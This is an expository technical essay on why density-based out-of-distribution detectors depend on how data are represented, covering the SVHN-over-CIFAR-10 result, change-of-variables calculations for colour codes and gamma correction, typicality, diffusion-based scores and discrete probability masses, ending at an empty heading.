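# Representation invariance in density-based out-of-distribution detection, and why density ratios are the usual remedy

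## Using probability density to spot unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to identify inputs to a machine-learning system that do not come from the distribution that produced its training data. Inputs that do come from that distribution are called in-distribution. A long-standing method fits a probability density to the training inputs and flags any new input where that density is low. However, the density at a point depends on how the data are represented as numbers. The same photograph has different densities in different colour codes, so a detector can flag it in one code but not in another. The usual remedy is to divide by a second density at the same point, which cancels the dependence on representation.

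### The task

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs, horses and trucks, can only return one of those ten labels. Given a photograph of a house number from the SVHN collection, it will still return a label such as "dog" or "truck", possibly with high confidence. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites a milder case, in which rotating a handwritten digit was enough to make a network confident that it was a different digit. If other software acts on the label, it would help to flag the unfamiliar input first.

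A classifier's own confidence can fail completely to flag inputs that are far from every class. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, describes a confidence test called the reject option, which accepts the classifier's answer if its largest class probability exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the case to, say, a human expert. This is sensible for inputs on the border between two classes, but it can miss inputs far from both. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −1 and +1. By the formula Bishop derives for this kind of problem, the probability of the right-hand class at a point x is 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). At x = 0 this is 0.5, and the reject option correctly declines to answer. At x = 10, where there is essentially no training data, it differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion, so the reject option accepts the answer at any practical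 threshold.

The reason is in Bayes' theorem:

p(class | x) = p(x | class) · P(class) / p(x)

The divisor p(x) is the overall density of inputs at x. Dividing by it makes the class probabilities add up to one, whether p(x) is large or tiny. It is about 0.24 at x = 0 but less than 10^−18 at x = 10. The class probabilities lack this information, so the density method models p(x) separately.

### Density is not probability

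Suppose a bus arrives within a half-hour window. It has a 20% chance of arriving in the first minute and an 80% chance of arriving in the remaining 29, with the probability spread evenly within each period. Density is probability per unit of volume, and in one dimension volume is length, here a length of time. During the first minute the density is 0.2 divided by a sixtieth of an hour, or 12 per hour. Afterwards it is about 1.66 per hour.

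Neither number is a probability, since probabilities do not exceed 1. A probability comes from adding up (integrating) the density over some stretch of time, and any single instant has probability zero. A period can therefore have the highest density and still be improbable. The first minute is about seven times as dense as any later one, yet its probability is only one in five.

Those figures are "per hour" because a density is defined relative to a way of measuring the size of a region, called the reference measure. If a region has probability P and size μ, the density at a point is the limit of P/μ as the region shrinks to that point, written dP/dμ. For continuous data, μ is nearly always ordinary length, area or volume (Lebesgue measure). Most papers don't mention it, though *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) does. For discrete data, μ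 can instead be the number of values in a region, so the density of a value is its probability.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and "volume" means volume in that space. Intuitions about volume in everyday objects such as buses don't apply well in so many dimensions.

### Bishop's recipe

The classic statement of the method is *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), also by Bishop. The worry there was industrial: a trained network might meet inputs in routine use that differ significantly from its training data, and its outputs might then be unreliable. The test case was monitoring the flow of oil in pipelines. In the form in which Le Lan and Dinh describe it, the recipe goes like this:

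1. Fit a density model to the training inputs. In practice this means adjusting the model's parameters until the average log-density of the training inputs is as high as possible.
2. Choose a threshold λ so that the region where the density exceeds λ holds, say, 95% of the training distribution. One can do this by scoring some held-out training data and placing λ where 5% of it falls below.
3. Compute the density of each new input, and flag the input if the result is below λ.

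Log-density used in this way is called the density score. Taking the logarithm keeps the numbers manageable and doesn't change which points are flagged as unfamiliar, because it preserves their order.

The 95% fixes how often the detector raises a false alarm, about one time in twenty on in-distribution data. It does not fix which points the detector flags, because, as Le Lan and Dinh point out, infinitely many regions hold 95% of any continuous distribution. For a bell curve of mean 0 and variance 1, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 is one of them. So is everything below 1.645. So is the whole line except for a sliver between about −0.063 and 0.063, which would make the most central values the anomalies. Bishop's recipe selects the first of these regions, and in general it selects the region with the smallest volume. Volume is doing real work here, then, and volume comes from the reference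 measure. (Bishop himself read the recipe as a comparison with a second density that is uniform.)

### Where the densities come from

A bell curve cannot model 3,072 pixel values well, so researchers estimate the densities with deep generative models, neural networks otherwise used to produce new images, sound or text. Four families of these models are relevant here.

- A normalising flow is an invertible network that maps each image to a point under a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The density of the image is the Gaussian density at that point, multiplied by the factor by which the map stretches volume nearby. The value is exact.
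- An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the predictions together. The value is again exact.
- A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image from a handful of hidden variables. The exact density would require a sum over every setting of those variables, which is out of reach, so what one gets in practice is a lower bound.
- A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise from it in many small steps. Its standard training objective also comes from a lower bound, although some later versions allow a direct calculation, up to numerical error.

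"Exact" means only that the number is the model's own density at that point. It is no promise that the model matches the data.

Two measures appear throughout the literature. Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 log-density divided by the number of input values, so lower values mean higher density. A density spread evenly over all 256 levels of every colour value gives 8 bits per dimension, with volume measured in units of one level. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates a detector without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that the detector's score ranks a random OOD input as more anomalous than a random in-distribution one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random ranking gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank in-distribution inputs as more anomalous than OOD ones.

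### The house-number result

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10 and measured the density it assigned to CIFAR-10 test images and to SVHN house numbers. They did the same with FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) as the training data and MNIST (handwritten digits) as the unfamiliar data. For comparison, they also trained Glow on SVHN and on MNIST.

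| Glow trained on | Scored on test images from | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The model assigned higher density to the SVHN house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on, by a little over one bit per dimension. Over 3,072 dimensions, the gap is about 3,300 bits, so the typical house number had a density higher by a factor nearly a thousand digits long. A handful of odd images could not explain this, because the histogram of SVHN scores as a whole was shifted toward higher values. A detector that flags low density would therefore do worse than chance on this pair of datasets.

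In the third row of the table, a model trained on house numbers gives them 2.057 bits per dimension. The CIFAR-10 model, which was not trained on any, needs only a third of a bit more. House numbers seem to take few bits to describe under either model. This fits two other findings of Nalisnick and colleagues. The effect runs only one way, as a Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 the higher density. Images of a single constant colour also got the highest density of anything they tried (0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model).

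Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with a PixelCNN and a VAE, and with other pairs of datasets. For instance, a Glow trained on photographs of celebrities gave SVHN a higher density than the celebrity photographs. Averaging five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged, which suggests that the reversal did not come from one unlucky training run. Stopping the training early would not have helped either, because the two curves never crossed during training. The choice of model does make some difference. A follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), noted that the densities of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap less dramatically for PixelCNN and VAEs than for Glow.

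They also split the flow's log-density into its two terms. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for the house numbers, roughly as one would hope, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed it. The volume term doesn't seem to fully explain the result, because the house numbers still got higher densities when the researchers rebuilt Glow to make that term identical for every input. For this restricted model, they calculated that, approximately, a dataset should get higher density than the training data if it has about the same average pixel values but less variance, as SVHN does. The calculation also predicts that fading an image towards mid-grey will raise its density, which it did. I think this is decent support for the approximation, which the researchers themselves describe as crude, but it covers only the restricted flow.

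A density must integrate to one, and training raises it at the training images, but this only limits the *probability* left for other images, not their density. As with the bus's first minute, a tiny probability can produce an enormous density if the region is small enough. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* that all of MNIST fits inside a set of simple images that takes up about 10^−116 of the volume of the 784-dimensional space of possible images. A model could give this set one part in 10^16 of its probability, too little for anyone to notice in its samples, and the average density there would still be 10^100 times that of a uniform distribution.

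Dauncey and colleagues also repeated the original experiment with a Glow model and, for the first time, a diffusion model, training each separately on four image datasets. Both models showed the effect, and the choice of training set had surprisingly little influence on which datasets received the highest densities. For the diffusion model, however, they scored only the final denoising step, which produces the finished image. The result therefore shows that diffusion models are not obviously exempt, but it doesn't establish that their full density behaves the same way.

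Researchers have attributed the reversal to the low variance or visual simplicity of the favoured images, to the geometry of high-dimensional space (where the densest points can be quite untypical), to errors in the fitted density, and to the arbitrary choice of representation. More than one of these explanations could be correct, and the house-number result alone is not enough to distinguish between them. Le Lan and Dinh argue for the last explanation, which is the subject of what follows. They claim that density would be an unreliable guide to anomalies even if the model were perfect.

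## How a change of representation changes the density

Le Lan and Dinh start from a textbook formula for how converting data to a different representation changes its density. A smooth invertible map between representations is called a reparameterisation. It loses no information and preserves the probability of every region, but it can change a region's volume and therefore the density there.

### The change-of-variables formula

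Take a reparameterisation f, which turns each recorded value x into a new value y = f(x). Draw a tiny cell around x with volume v. The probability that a random input falls inside it is about p_X(x) · v. After the conversion, the same inputs fall inside a new cell around f(x), so the new cell has the same probability. Its volume is generally different. If f stretches volume near x by a factor s, then

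p_Y(f(x)) · s · v = p_X(x) · v

and v cancels.

To find s, note that a smooth map looks linear from close enough. The Jacobian matrix J_f(x) is the table of rates at which each new number changes with each old one, and it describes that linear approximation. A linear map turns a small cube into a slanted box, whose volume is the cube's volume times the absolute value of the matrix's determinant. So s = |det J_f(x)|, and

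p_Y(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J_f(x)|

When an invertible function f changes the representation, the density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together. The change-of-variables formula gives the size of this effect, and normalising flows such as Glow rely on it.

In logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

log p_Y(f(x)) = log p_X(x) − log |det J_f(x)|

The subtracted term depends on the map and the point but not on the distribution, so one can calculate without a density model how much a change of representation would shift an image's log-density.

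### Which maps keep the ranking

If each new value is a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant, the Jacobian matrix is the same everywhere, and every log-density shifts by the same amount. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides every density by 1.8. Dividing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 256 lowers every image's negative log-density by exactly 8 bits per dimension. A figure in bits per dimension therefore means little without the scale of the colour values, but the differences between images stay the same. If the log-density threshold shifts by the same amount as the log-densities, the detector flags the same images as before.

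*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) brought the problem to the attention of particle physicists. It puts standardisation (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) in this harmless group. Converting RGB to YCbCr, the colour encoding used in most JPEG files, is also harmless apart from rounding.

A non-linear map also preserves the ranking of points by density if it stretches volume equally everywhere. Most non-linear maps stretch volume more in some places than in others, so they change the densities of different points by different factors and can change the ranking.

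### An example with one number

Let X follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y = exp(−X). Kasieczka and colleagues use this map to illustrate the problem. Chemists use the same map with powers of 10 to convert pH to hydrogen ion concentration. The derivative of exp(−x) is −exp(−x), so the map stretches length near x by a factor of exp(−x), and the formula gives p_Y = p_X(x) · exp(x).

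| x | y = exp(−x) | Density in X | Density in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.718 | 0.242 | 0.089 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.242 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.054 | 0.399 |

The density at x = 0 is more than seven times the density at x = 2 in X, but the two points have equal density in Y. The points x = 1 and x = −1 have equal density in X, but in Y the density at x = 1 is e² (about 7.4) times the density at x = −1.

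The log-density in X is −x²/2 plus a constant. In Y it is x − x²/2 plus a constant, which equals −(x − 1)²/2 plus another constant, so the density in Y peaks at x = 1 and falls off equally on both sides. If we apply Bishop's recipe in each representation with a threshold that accepts 95% of the distribution, the detector in X accepts values between −1.96 and 1.96, and the detector in Y accepts values of y that correspond to x between about −1.65 and 3.65. A measurement of x = 3 is therefore an anomaly only in X, and x = −1.8 is an anomaly only in Y.

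Neither detector has made a mistake in the usual sense, since both use the exact density and both raise false alarms on 5% of in-distribution data. Choosing a new threshold after the conversion did not help because the conversion had changed how the points rank by density.

### RGB and HSV

Colour codes are a more realistic example. RGB records how much red, green and blue a pixel contains. HSV records the same pixel as a hue (its position on a colour wheel), a saturation (how far it is from grey) and a value (the level of its largest channel). All six numbers are scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Let M be the largest of the three RGB channels, m the smallest, and C = M − m. The value is M and the saturation is C/M, or 1 − m/M. The hue wheel has six sectors, one for each ordering of the channels, and the middle channel's position between m and M determines the position within a sector.

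The determinant is easy to find because value depends only on M, saturation only on M and m, and hue on all three channels. That makes the Jacobian matrix triangular, so its determinant is, up to sign, the product of three rates:

- Value changes with M at a rate of 1.
- With M fixed, saturation changes with m at a rate of 1/M.
- With M and m fixed, hue changes with the middle channel at a rate of 1/(6C), since the channel has to travel a distance C to cross one sixth of the wheel.

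For each pixel, |det J| = 1/(6MC), so the density in HSV is 6MC times the density in RGB. Dark pixels (small M) and grey pixels (small C) lose density. Near grey, a tiny change in one channel changes the hue a lot, so greyish colours occupy a large volume in HSV and their probability is spread thinly.

| Pixel (R, G, B) | M | C | Volume factor | Density in HSV relative to RGB | Change in bits per dimension |
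|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyish (0.5, 0.45, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.33 | 0.30 | +0.58 |
| Saturated (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.23 | 4.32 | −0.70 |

The conversion treats each pixel separately, so an image's density changes by the product of its pixels' factors. Suppose two images have the same density in RGB, one made entirely of pixels like the greyish one and the other entirely of pixels like the saturated one. In HSV, their log-densities differ by 1.28 bits per dimension, which is more than the 1.07-bit gap between the CIFAR-10 and SVHN averages in the original house-number experiment.

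Real photographs mix many kinds of pixel, which evens out some of this. Dauncey and colleagues computed the volume factor for the first 20 images of the CIFAR-10 test set. All 20 lost density in HSV, by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. The average shift isn't informative, since measuring hue in degrees instead of on a scale from 0 to 1 would add 2.8 bits per dimension to every image. But the spread of 1.58 bits per dimension can change how the images rank by density. If the two most extreme images both had 3.46 bits per dimension in RGB, the CIFAR-10 average, they would have about 3.64 and 5.22 in HSV.

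So the choice between two everyday colour codes can move individual photographs relative to each other by more than the average distance between photographs and house numbers. There are some limits to what this establishes:

- Dauncey and colleagues computed volume factors only. They did not retrain a model in HSV or test a detector there. The formula describes one fixed distribution recorded in two ways, whereas a network trained afresh on HSV values might learn a somewhat different distribution.
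- The 1.58 bits is a range across 20 single images, while the 1.07 bits is a difference between two averages. The 20 images were all from CIFAR-10, so the calculation does not reveal whether the average gap to SVHN would widen, narrow or reverse in HSV.
- An exactly grey pixel has C = 0 and no hue, and the formula breaks down there. Dauncey and colleagues avoided this by first adding random noise of about one brightness level to each channel. For a wholly grey picture, the size of the shift then depends on the noise. Halving the noise would add another third of a bit per dimension.

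### Gamma correction

HSV is a fairly unusual input for a neural network, but a subtler change of representation happens in nearly all digital photography. Image files don't normally store the intensity of light. They store roughly its 2.2th root, which leaves more of the available levels for dark tones. Software that needs the intensity recovers it with u = x^2.2, where x is the stored value on a scale from 0 to 1. (The usual standard, sRGB, has a slightly different curve.)

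The derivative of u with respect to x is 2.2 · x^1.2. At x = 0.1 this is 0.139, so the density is 7.2 times higher in u, a drop of 2.85 bits per dimension. At x = 0.9 it is 1.94, so the density roughly halves, a rise of 0.96 bits per dimension. Density increases for values below about 0.52 and decreases for values above it. A uniformly dark image at 0.1 therefore shifts by 3.8 bits per dimension relative to a uniformly bright one at 0.9, about three and a half times the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Photographs with a normal mix of tones would shift much less.

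Undoing gamma correction raises the density of dark pixels, and converting to HSV lowers it. Whether a density score favours dark images therefore depends on the representation.

Le Lan and Dinh construct maps that give each point nearly any chosen density, but gamma correction also changes densities without being designed to do so. Le Lan and Dinh also point out that datasets already contain choices of this kind. Manufacturers have tuned the colour response of film and sensors to look good on reference portraits, and the images in datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN were shrunk by some arbitrary method. Someone who trains a density model on the files accepts these choices, usually without knowing what they were.

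### Typicality

The same issue affects scores meant to fix the density score. The best known is the typicality score, which *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* introduced in response to the house-number result. It is motivated by how normal distributions behave in many dimensions. With d dimensions and standard deviation σ in each, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie at a distance of about σ√d from it. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 55 standard deviations. If such a distribution had a plain grey image at its centre, that image would have the highest density, but no sample would look like it. Similarly, the model trained on FashionMNIST never generated an all-black image, even though it assigned one a very high density.

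The typicality score therefore flags inputs whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. It is the distance between an input's log-density and the average log-density:

|log p(x) − average of log p|

In practice the average comes from the training images. For the normal distribution above, the score is ½|d − r²/σ²|, where r is the distance from the centre, so it is zero at r = σ√d. The test can also take a batch of inputs and average their log-densities before the comparison.

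In the exp(−X) example, the typicality score in X is half of |1 − x²|, so x = 1 scores 0, which is perfectly typical, and x = 2 scores 1.5. In Y, both the average log-density and each point's log-density change, and the score becomes |x + ½ − x²/2|. Now x = 1 scores 1 and x = 2 scores 0.5. The score therefore ranks x = 2 as more anomalous than x = 1 in X but less anomalous in Y. The perfectly typical points in Y are at about x = −0.41 and x = 2.41.

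Subtracting the average cancels the volume factor of any map that stretches volume equally everywhere, because the factor appears in both terms. A linear map therefore leaves the typicality score itself unchanged, not just the ranking. Variation in the factor from point to point doesn't cancel, so the score still depends on the representation. Larger batches don't remove this dependence, because a batch of unfamiliar images can have a different average volume factor from the training images.

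Typicality is motivated by the fact that a normal distribution's density is highest at its centre, but even this depends on the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh take a three-dimensional standard normal distribution and record each point by its distance r from the centre and two angles, instead of Cartesian coordinates. This multiplies the density by r² and by the sine of one of the angles. The density is then zero at the centre and highest at r = √2, in the directions where the sine is 1. In these coordinates, an ordinary density score would reject the centre without using typicality.

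### The slope of the log-density

A detector could also use the data gradient, the derivative of log p(x) with respect to the input values, which measures how steeply the log-density changes around an input. (Papers on diffusion models call this gradient "the score", which is unrelated to an OOD score.) Adding a constant to the log-density does not change the gradient, so it might seem safer to use than the density.

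For an invertible map, *Score Augmentation for Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the following rule, in which J is the Jacobian matrix of f at x and J^(−T) is its inverse, transposed:

∇_y log p_Y(y) = J^(−T) · ( ∇_x log p_X(x) − ∇_x log |det J| )

The second term inside the brackets is the slope of the volume factor, which is zero only if the factor is constant. The matrix in front then stretches or shrinks the bracketed result by different amounts in different directions.

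*Score Change of Variables* (Robbins, 2024) derives an equivalent rule and a simpler version for a single variable. For Y = exp(−X), the single-variable rule changes the slope of the log-density from −x in X to (x − 1) · exp(x) in Y. The size of the slope therefore changes from 0 to 1 at x = 0 and from 1 to 0 at x = 1.

With more than one variable, ranking inputs by the length of the data gradient is less stable than ranking them by density, because even a linear map can change the gradient ranking, while it leaves the density ranking unchanged. Suppose the data gradient is (3, 0) at one input and (0, 2) at another, so the first is steeper. Doubling the scale of the first coordinate halves the slope in that direction, so the gradients become (1.5, 0) and (0, 2), and the second is now steeper. Only a map that stretches every direction equally, such as a rotation or a change of units common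 to all coordinates, is sure to preserve the order of the gradients' lengths.

Changing the representation doesn't affect the derivatives of the log-density with respect to the model's parameters, because the volume factor doesn't depend on those parameters. Dauncey and colleagues use these derivatives for their detector.

### Reconstruction error

Some detectors don't use densities. An autoencoder, for example, uses one network to compress the input into a few numbers and another to reconstruct the input from them. It is trained only on familiar data, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly. The usual OOD score is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction.

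That definition uses a distance, which depends on the representation even though no determinant appears. If a reconstruction misses by a small vector e in the old representation, it misses by about J · e in the new one. With gamma correction, a small error at a stored value of 0.9 becomes 14 times as large in u as an equal error at 0.1. The score squares the errors, so the error at 0.9 counts nearly 200 times as much.

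That calculation holds the reconstruction fixed. Kasieczka and colleagues went further and compared autoencoders that they had trained in different coordinates. Their familiar data consisted of pairs of independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and their anomalies were the same except that the mean was 1. An autoencoder that compressed the two numbers into one detected the anomalies reasonably well. They then applied one of two functions to each number and repeated the experiment:

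- The first function was the cumulative distribution function of the familiar data, which spreads that data evenly between 0 and 1. The autoencoder could no longer identify the anomalies.
- The second function was tanh(x + 2), which squeezes large values together just below 1. The autoencoder became systematically wrong and preferentially accepted the anomalies.

A normalising flow with a density score failed in the same two ways. The change-of-variables formula explains the flow's second failure. After the tanh map, the density of the familiar data is about 19 times as high at x = 1 in both coordinates, the centre of the anomalies, as at x = 0 in both, the centre of the familiar data. The formula does not directly determine the autoencoder's errors, which also depend on its architecture and training. Kasieczka and colleagues deliberately chose extreme maps, so the experiment shows that reconstruction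 error can fail in this way but gives little indication of how often it would with ordinary data.

### Scores from diffusion models

Many recent detectors use diffusion models, and several of them no longer compute a density. A diffusion model is trained on images with added Gaussian noise and learns to predict the clean image from the noisy one. The noise normally has the same strength in every colour value of every pixel. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how probable each is given the noisy one. According to Tweedie's formula, this prediction equals the noisy image plus σ² times the data gradient of the noisy images' log-density, where σ² is the variance of the noise. A trained denoiser therefore gives access to the data gradient with almost no extra computation.

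The simplest diffusion score is again a reconstruction error. Noise is added to an image, the model removes it, and the score is the squared distance between the result and the original. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) show in *DUO* why this score can fail even with a perfect denoiser. They subtract the average error on in-distribution images from the average error on OOD images and divide the result into two parts. The first comes from the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. The second is the difference in how hard the two sets are to denoise, each with its own best denoiser, and can have either sign. If the OOD images are easy enough to denoise, the second part is negative and outweighs the first, so the OOD images get the lower error. This resembles the house-number result, but doesn't involve a density.

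This score depends on the representation in two ways, because the noise is equally strong in every pixel value and the error is a squared distance between pixel values. An image that is easy to denoise in stored pixel values may therefore not be easy to denoise in light intensities or in HSV.

In *EigenScore*, Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested the size of the data gradient as an OOD score. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the values for CIFAR-10 overlapped heavily with those for the similar CIFAR-100, and the values for SVHN were lower than those for CIFAR-10. Their own score instead measures uncertainty about which clean image produced a given noisy image. It sums the largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the possible clean images, which measures how widely those images spread in the few directions where they vary most. EigenScore repeats this at several noise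 levels, standardises each result against the training data, and adds the results.

The cloud should be wider for unfamiliar images. Shoushtari and colleagues argue that the total spread, which equals the denoising error, is guaranteed to be larger on OOD data on average. The inequality behind this claim compares two denoisers on the same OOD images, where a denoiser trained on other data can't have a lower error than one trained on those images. A detector has to compare one denoiser's error on two sets of images, and the decomposition in *DUO* allows either set to have the larger error. The evidence for EigenScore's accuracy therefore comes more from its experiments than from this guarantee. In them, it improved AUROC by up to 5 percentage points over the best competing method.

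The eigenvalues are variances in pixel units, and the noise that creates the cloud is pixel noise. To estimate the eigenvalues, the algorithm nudges the noisy image slightly in pixel space and measures how far the denoiser's output moves. Standardising against the training data cancels a factor only if it is the same for all images. *DUO* also measures how strongly the network's intermediate features respond to small nudges of equal length in random pixel directions.

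*SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) divides the squared length of the data gradient by the curvature of the log-density, defined here as minus the sum of its second derivatives. These two quantities have the same average over a distribution, so their ratio should be near 1 for ordinary inputs. For a normal distribution with d dimensions, the ratio is exactly r²/(dσ²), which is 1 on the shell where the samples lie. SCOPED is therefore related to typicality. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the ratio need not be 1 for all typical points when the data are not normal. SCOPED allows for this by learning the ratio's usual range from in-distribution data.

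Changing the units of all pixel values alike leaves the ratio unchanged, provided the noise is rescaled with them. More general maps can change it, as the one-variable example shows, leaving out the added noise for simplicity. The ratio is x² in X and (x − 1)²/x in Y, so it goes from 1 to 0 at x = 1 and from 4 to 0.5 at x = 2. The two averages are still equal in Y, but different points have ratios close to 1. SCOPED also adds equally strong Gaussian noise to every pixel value before it computes anything, and *Geometry over Density* (2026), another detector built on the data gradient, does the same.

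It would take experiments to find out how much the accuracy of these detectors would change in HSV. But the formulas show that taking the density out of the score does not end the score's dependence on representation, because the score then depends on pixel distance or pixel noise instead of pixel volume.

One could convert the noise and the distances along with the data. For a diffusion process, Robbins gives the exact rule, which is to multiply the noise by the Jacobian matrix of the conversion. Noise that was equally strong in every direction then becomes uneven and varies from place to place. For example, changing the middle channel by 0.01 moves the hue of the greyish pixel above by 0.017, but that of the saturated pixel by only 0.002. A detector that made all these adjustments would give the same results in HSV as in RGB, but it would be treating RGB as the true representation and HSV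 as a way of storing it. That choice of RGB would still need to be justified.

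## Pixel codes and text tokens: the case of discrete data

The change-of-variables formula applies to continuous data, but image files (whole numbers from 0 to 255) and texts (strings of characters) are discrete. Each possible image or string has its own probability, called its probability mass, rather than a density per unit of volume. Relabeling the outcomes one to one doesn't change their probabilities, and no Jacobian determinant appears because there is no volume to stretch. One could therefore object that the whole problem comes from treating pixels as continuous, and that a detector that scores files by mass avoids it.

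### A reversible colour code

The objection is right about exact relabelling. *GOLLIC* (2022), a method for lossless image compression, converts each pixel with a colour transform in whole numbers:

Y = round((R + 2G + B)/4), Cr = R − G, Cb = B − G

The rounding loses no information. The expression being rounded equals G + (Cr + Cb)/4, and G is a whole number, so rounding affects only (Cr + Cb)/4. A decoder can compute that term from Cr and Cb, round it, and subtract it from Y to recover G, as long as halves always round in the same direction. For example, the pixel (200, 120, 61) becomes Y = 125, Cr = 80 and Cb = −59. The decoder rounds (80 − 59)/4 to 5, which gives G = 125 − 5 = 120, then R = 120 + 80 = 200 and B = 120 − 59 = 61.

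Every image therefore has exactly the same mass in the new code as in RGB. Such transforms are in everyday use, and *The JPEG XL Image Coding System* (2025) describes a choice of seven. The map need not be linear either. A lookup table that undoes gamma correction leaves every mass alone, provided no two of the 256 levels end up as the same number. (Sixteen bits are not quite enough for this, because levels 0 and 1 both round to 0.)

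As with HSV, retraining the network on the new code could change the probabilities it assigns. Cr and Cb run from −255 to 255, so the code has about 67 million possible triples for only 16.8 million colours, and the retrained network might assign some probability to the unused triples.

### Rounding to HSV

Converting 8-bit RGB to 8-bit HSV merges some colours through rounding, so it is not a relabelling. Of the 16.8 million RGB colours, 195,841 have a largest channel of 255. These all have the same value (V) in HSV, so only hue and saturation can distinguish them, and those have 256 × 256 = 65,536 combinations, or about one for every three colours. Repeating this count for every V shows that 8-bit HSV can keep at most 10.3 million colours distinct.

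For instance, if the hue wheel has 256 equal steps, the six oranges from (255, 99, 0) to (255, 104, 0) all get the same code. That code's probability is the sum of theirs, so if the oranges were equally common, the code would be six times as probable as each of them. For an image made of such pixels, this is a change of 0.86 bits per dimension.

The continuous formula also raises the density of a fully bright, fully saturated colour by a factor of six, matching the number of colours merged here. The match fails for dark colours, where the formula lowers the density. A single colour's mass cannot spread over several codes, so most dark HSV codes go unused.

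### Splitting one category into ten

Mass also changes when an outcome is split into finer categories. Suppose 66% of a vet's patients are cats, 30% are dogs and 4% are tortoises. Tortoises have the least mass, so they score as the most anomalous. The vet then replaces "dog" with ten breeds, each making up 3% of patients. Every dog now scores as more anomalous than every tortoise, although the patients are the same.

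The new records also contain the breed, so this isn't a one-to-one relabelling. Probability mass is still invariant under one-to-one relabellings, but that doesn't help the vet decide which list of categories to use.

Le Lan and Dinh give a similar example using pixels. About 99.9% of their pixels are nearly black, spread evenly over 1,000 shades, while 0.1% are pure white and 0.01% are one particular dark grey. White is then about as probable as any single near-black shade, so a score based on probability mass rates them about the same and flags only the grey. A person would see the white specks as obvious anomalies and wouldn't see the grey at all. If we group the near-black shades into one category, white becomes about a thousand times rarer than black.

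They acknowledge that their argument from reparameterisation is "not directly applicable for discrete input spaces", but reply that one can construct analogous failures, because whether two similar inputs count as distinct or identical depends on arbitrary choices of category. For text, they list tokenisation, encoding and even the choice of language. They also accept that invertible maps do not affect probability masses. They do not object to mass-based methods that choose the categories deliberately, because the choice is then explicit prior knowledge.

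### Dequantisation

Many of the image densities in the literature stand in for probability masses. A flow such as Glow needs continuous data. If it is fitted directly to whole-number pixel values, it can put a narrow spike of density on each value, and halving the width of the spike doubles its height. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) points out that this allows arbitrarily high densities even on test data.

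The standard fix is dequantisation, which adds random noise between 0 and 1 to every colour value. A stored level of 120 becomes some number between 120 and 121, and a whole image becomes a random point in a cube with sides of length 1. The cube has volume 1, so the model's average density over it equals the probability that the model gives to the cube. That probability serves as the mass Q(x) of the stored image x:

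Q(x) = average of p(x + u) over the noise u

Training maximises the average of the log-density instead. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

average of log p(x + u) ≤ log Q(x)

*Flow++* (2019) uses this inequality to explain why spikes in the density can no longer raise the training objective without limit. The objective is at most log Q(x), which is at most zero because Q(x) is a probability.

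For example, suppose a pixel value has density 0.2 over half of its unit interval and 0.6 over the other half. Its probability mass is 0.4, which corresponds to a code length of 1.32 bits, but the negative average log-density is 1.53 bits. The two are equal only if the density is constant across the interval.

*PixelCNN++* (2017) reports 2.92 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 for a model that assigned mass to the pixel levels directly, and a bound of 3.11 for the same design with added noise. Some of that difference may come from training rather than from a loose bound. *Learning Discrete Distributions by Dequantization* (2020) describes a more flexible bound, in which the model learns what noise to add. Uniform noise remains common, and *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) still calls dequantisation standard practice.

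The cube reintroduces a dependence on the representation, because its sides are one level long in the code that the file uses. If we convert the noisy data to HSV, each cube becomes a curved box with the same mass. But if we start from HSV files and add noise of one HSV level, we get different boxes, which can have different masses.

Scoring by probability mass wouldn't have prevented the house-number result either. A PixelCNN normally assigns probabilities directly to the 256 pixel levels, and Nalisnick and colleagues found the reversal with PixelCNN too.

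### Every bitmap counts the same

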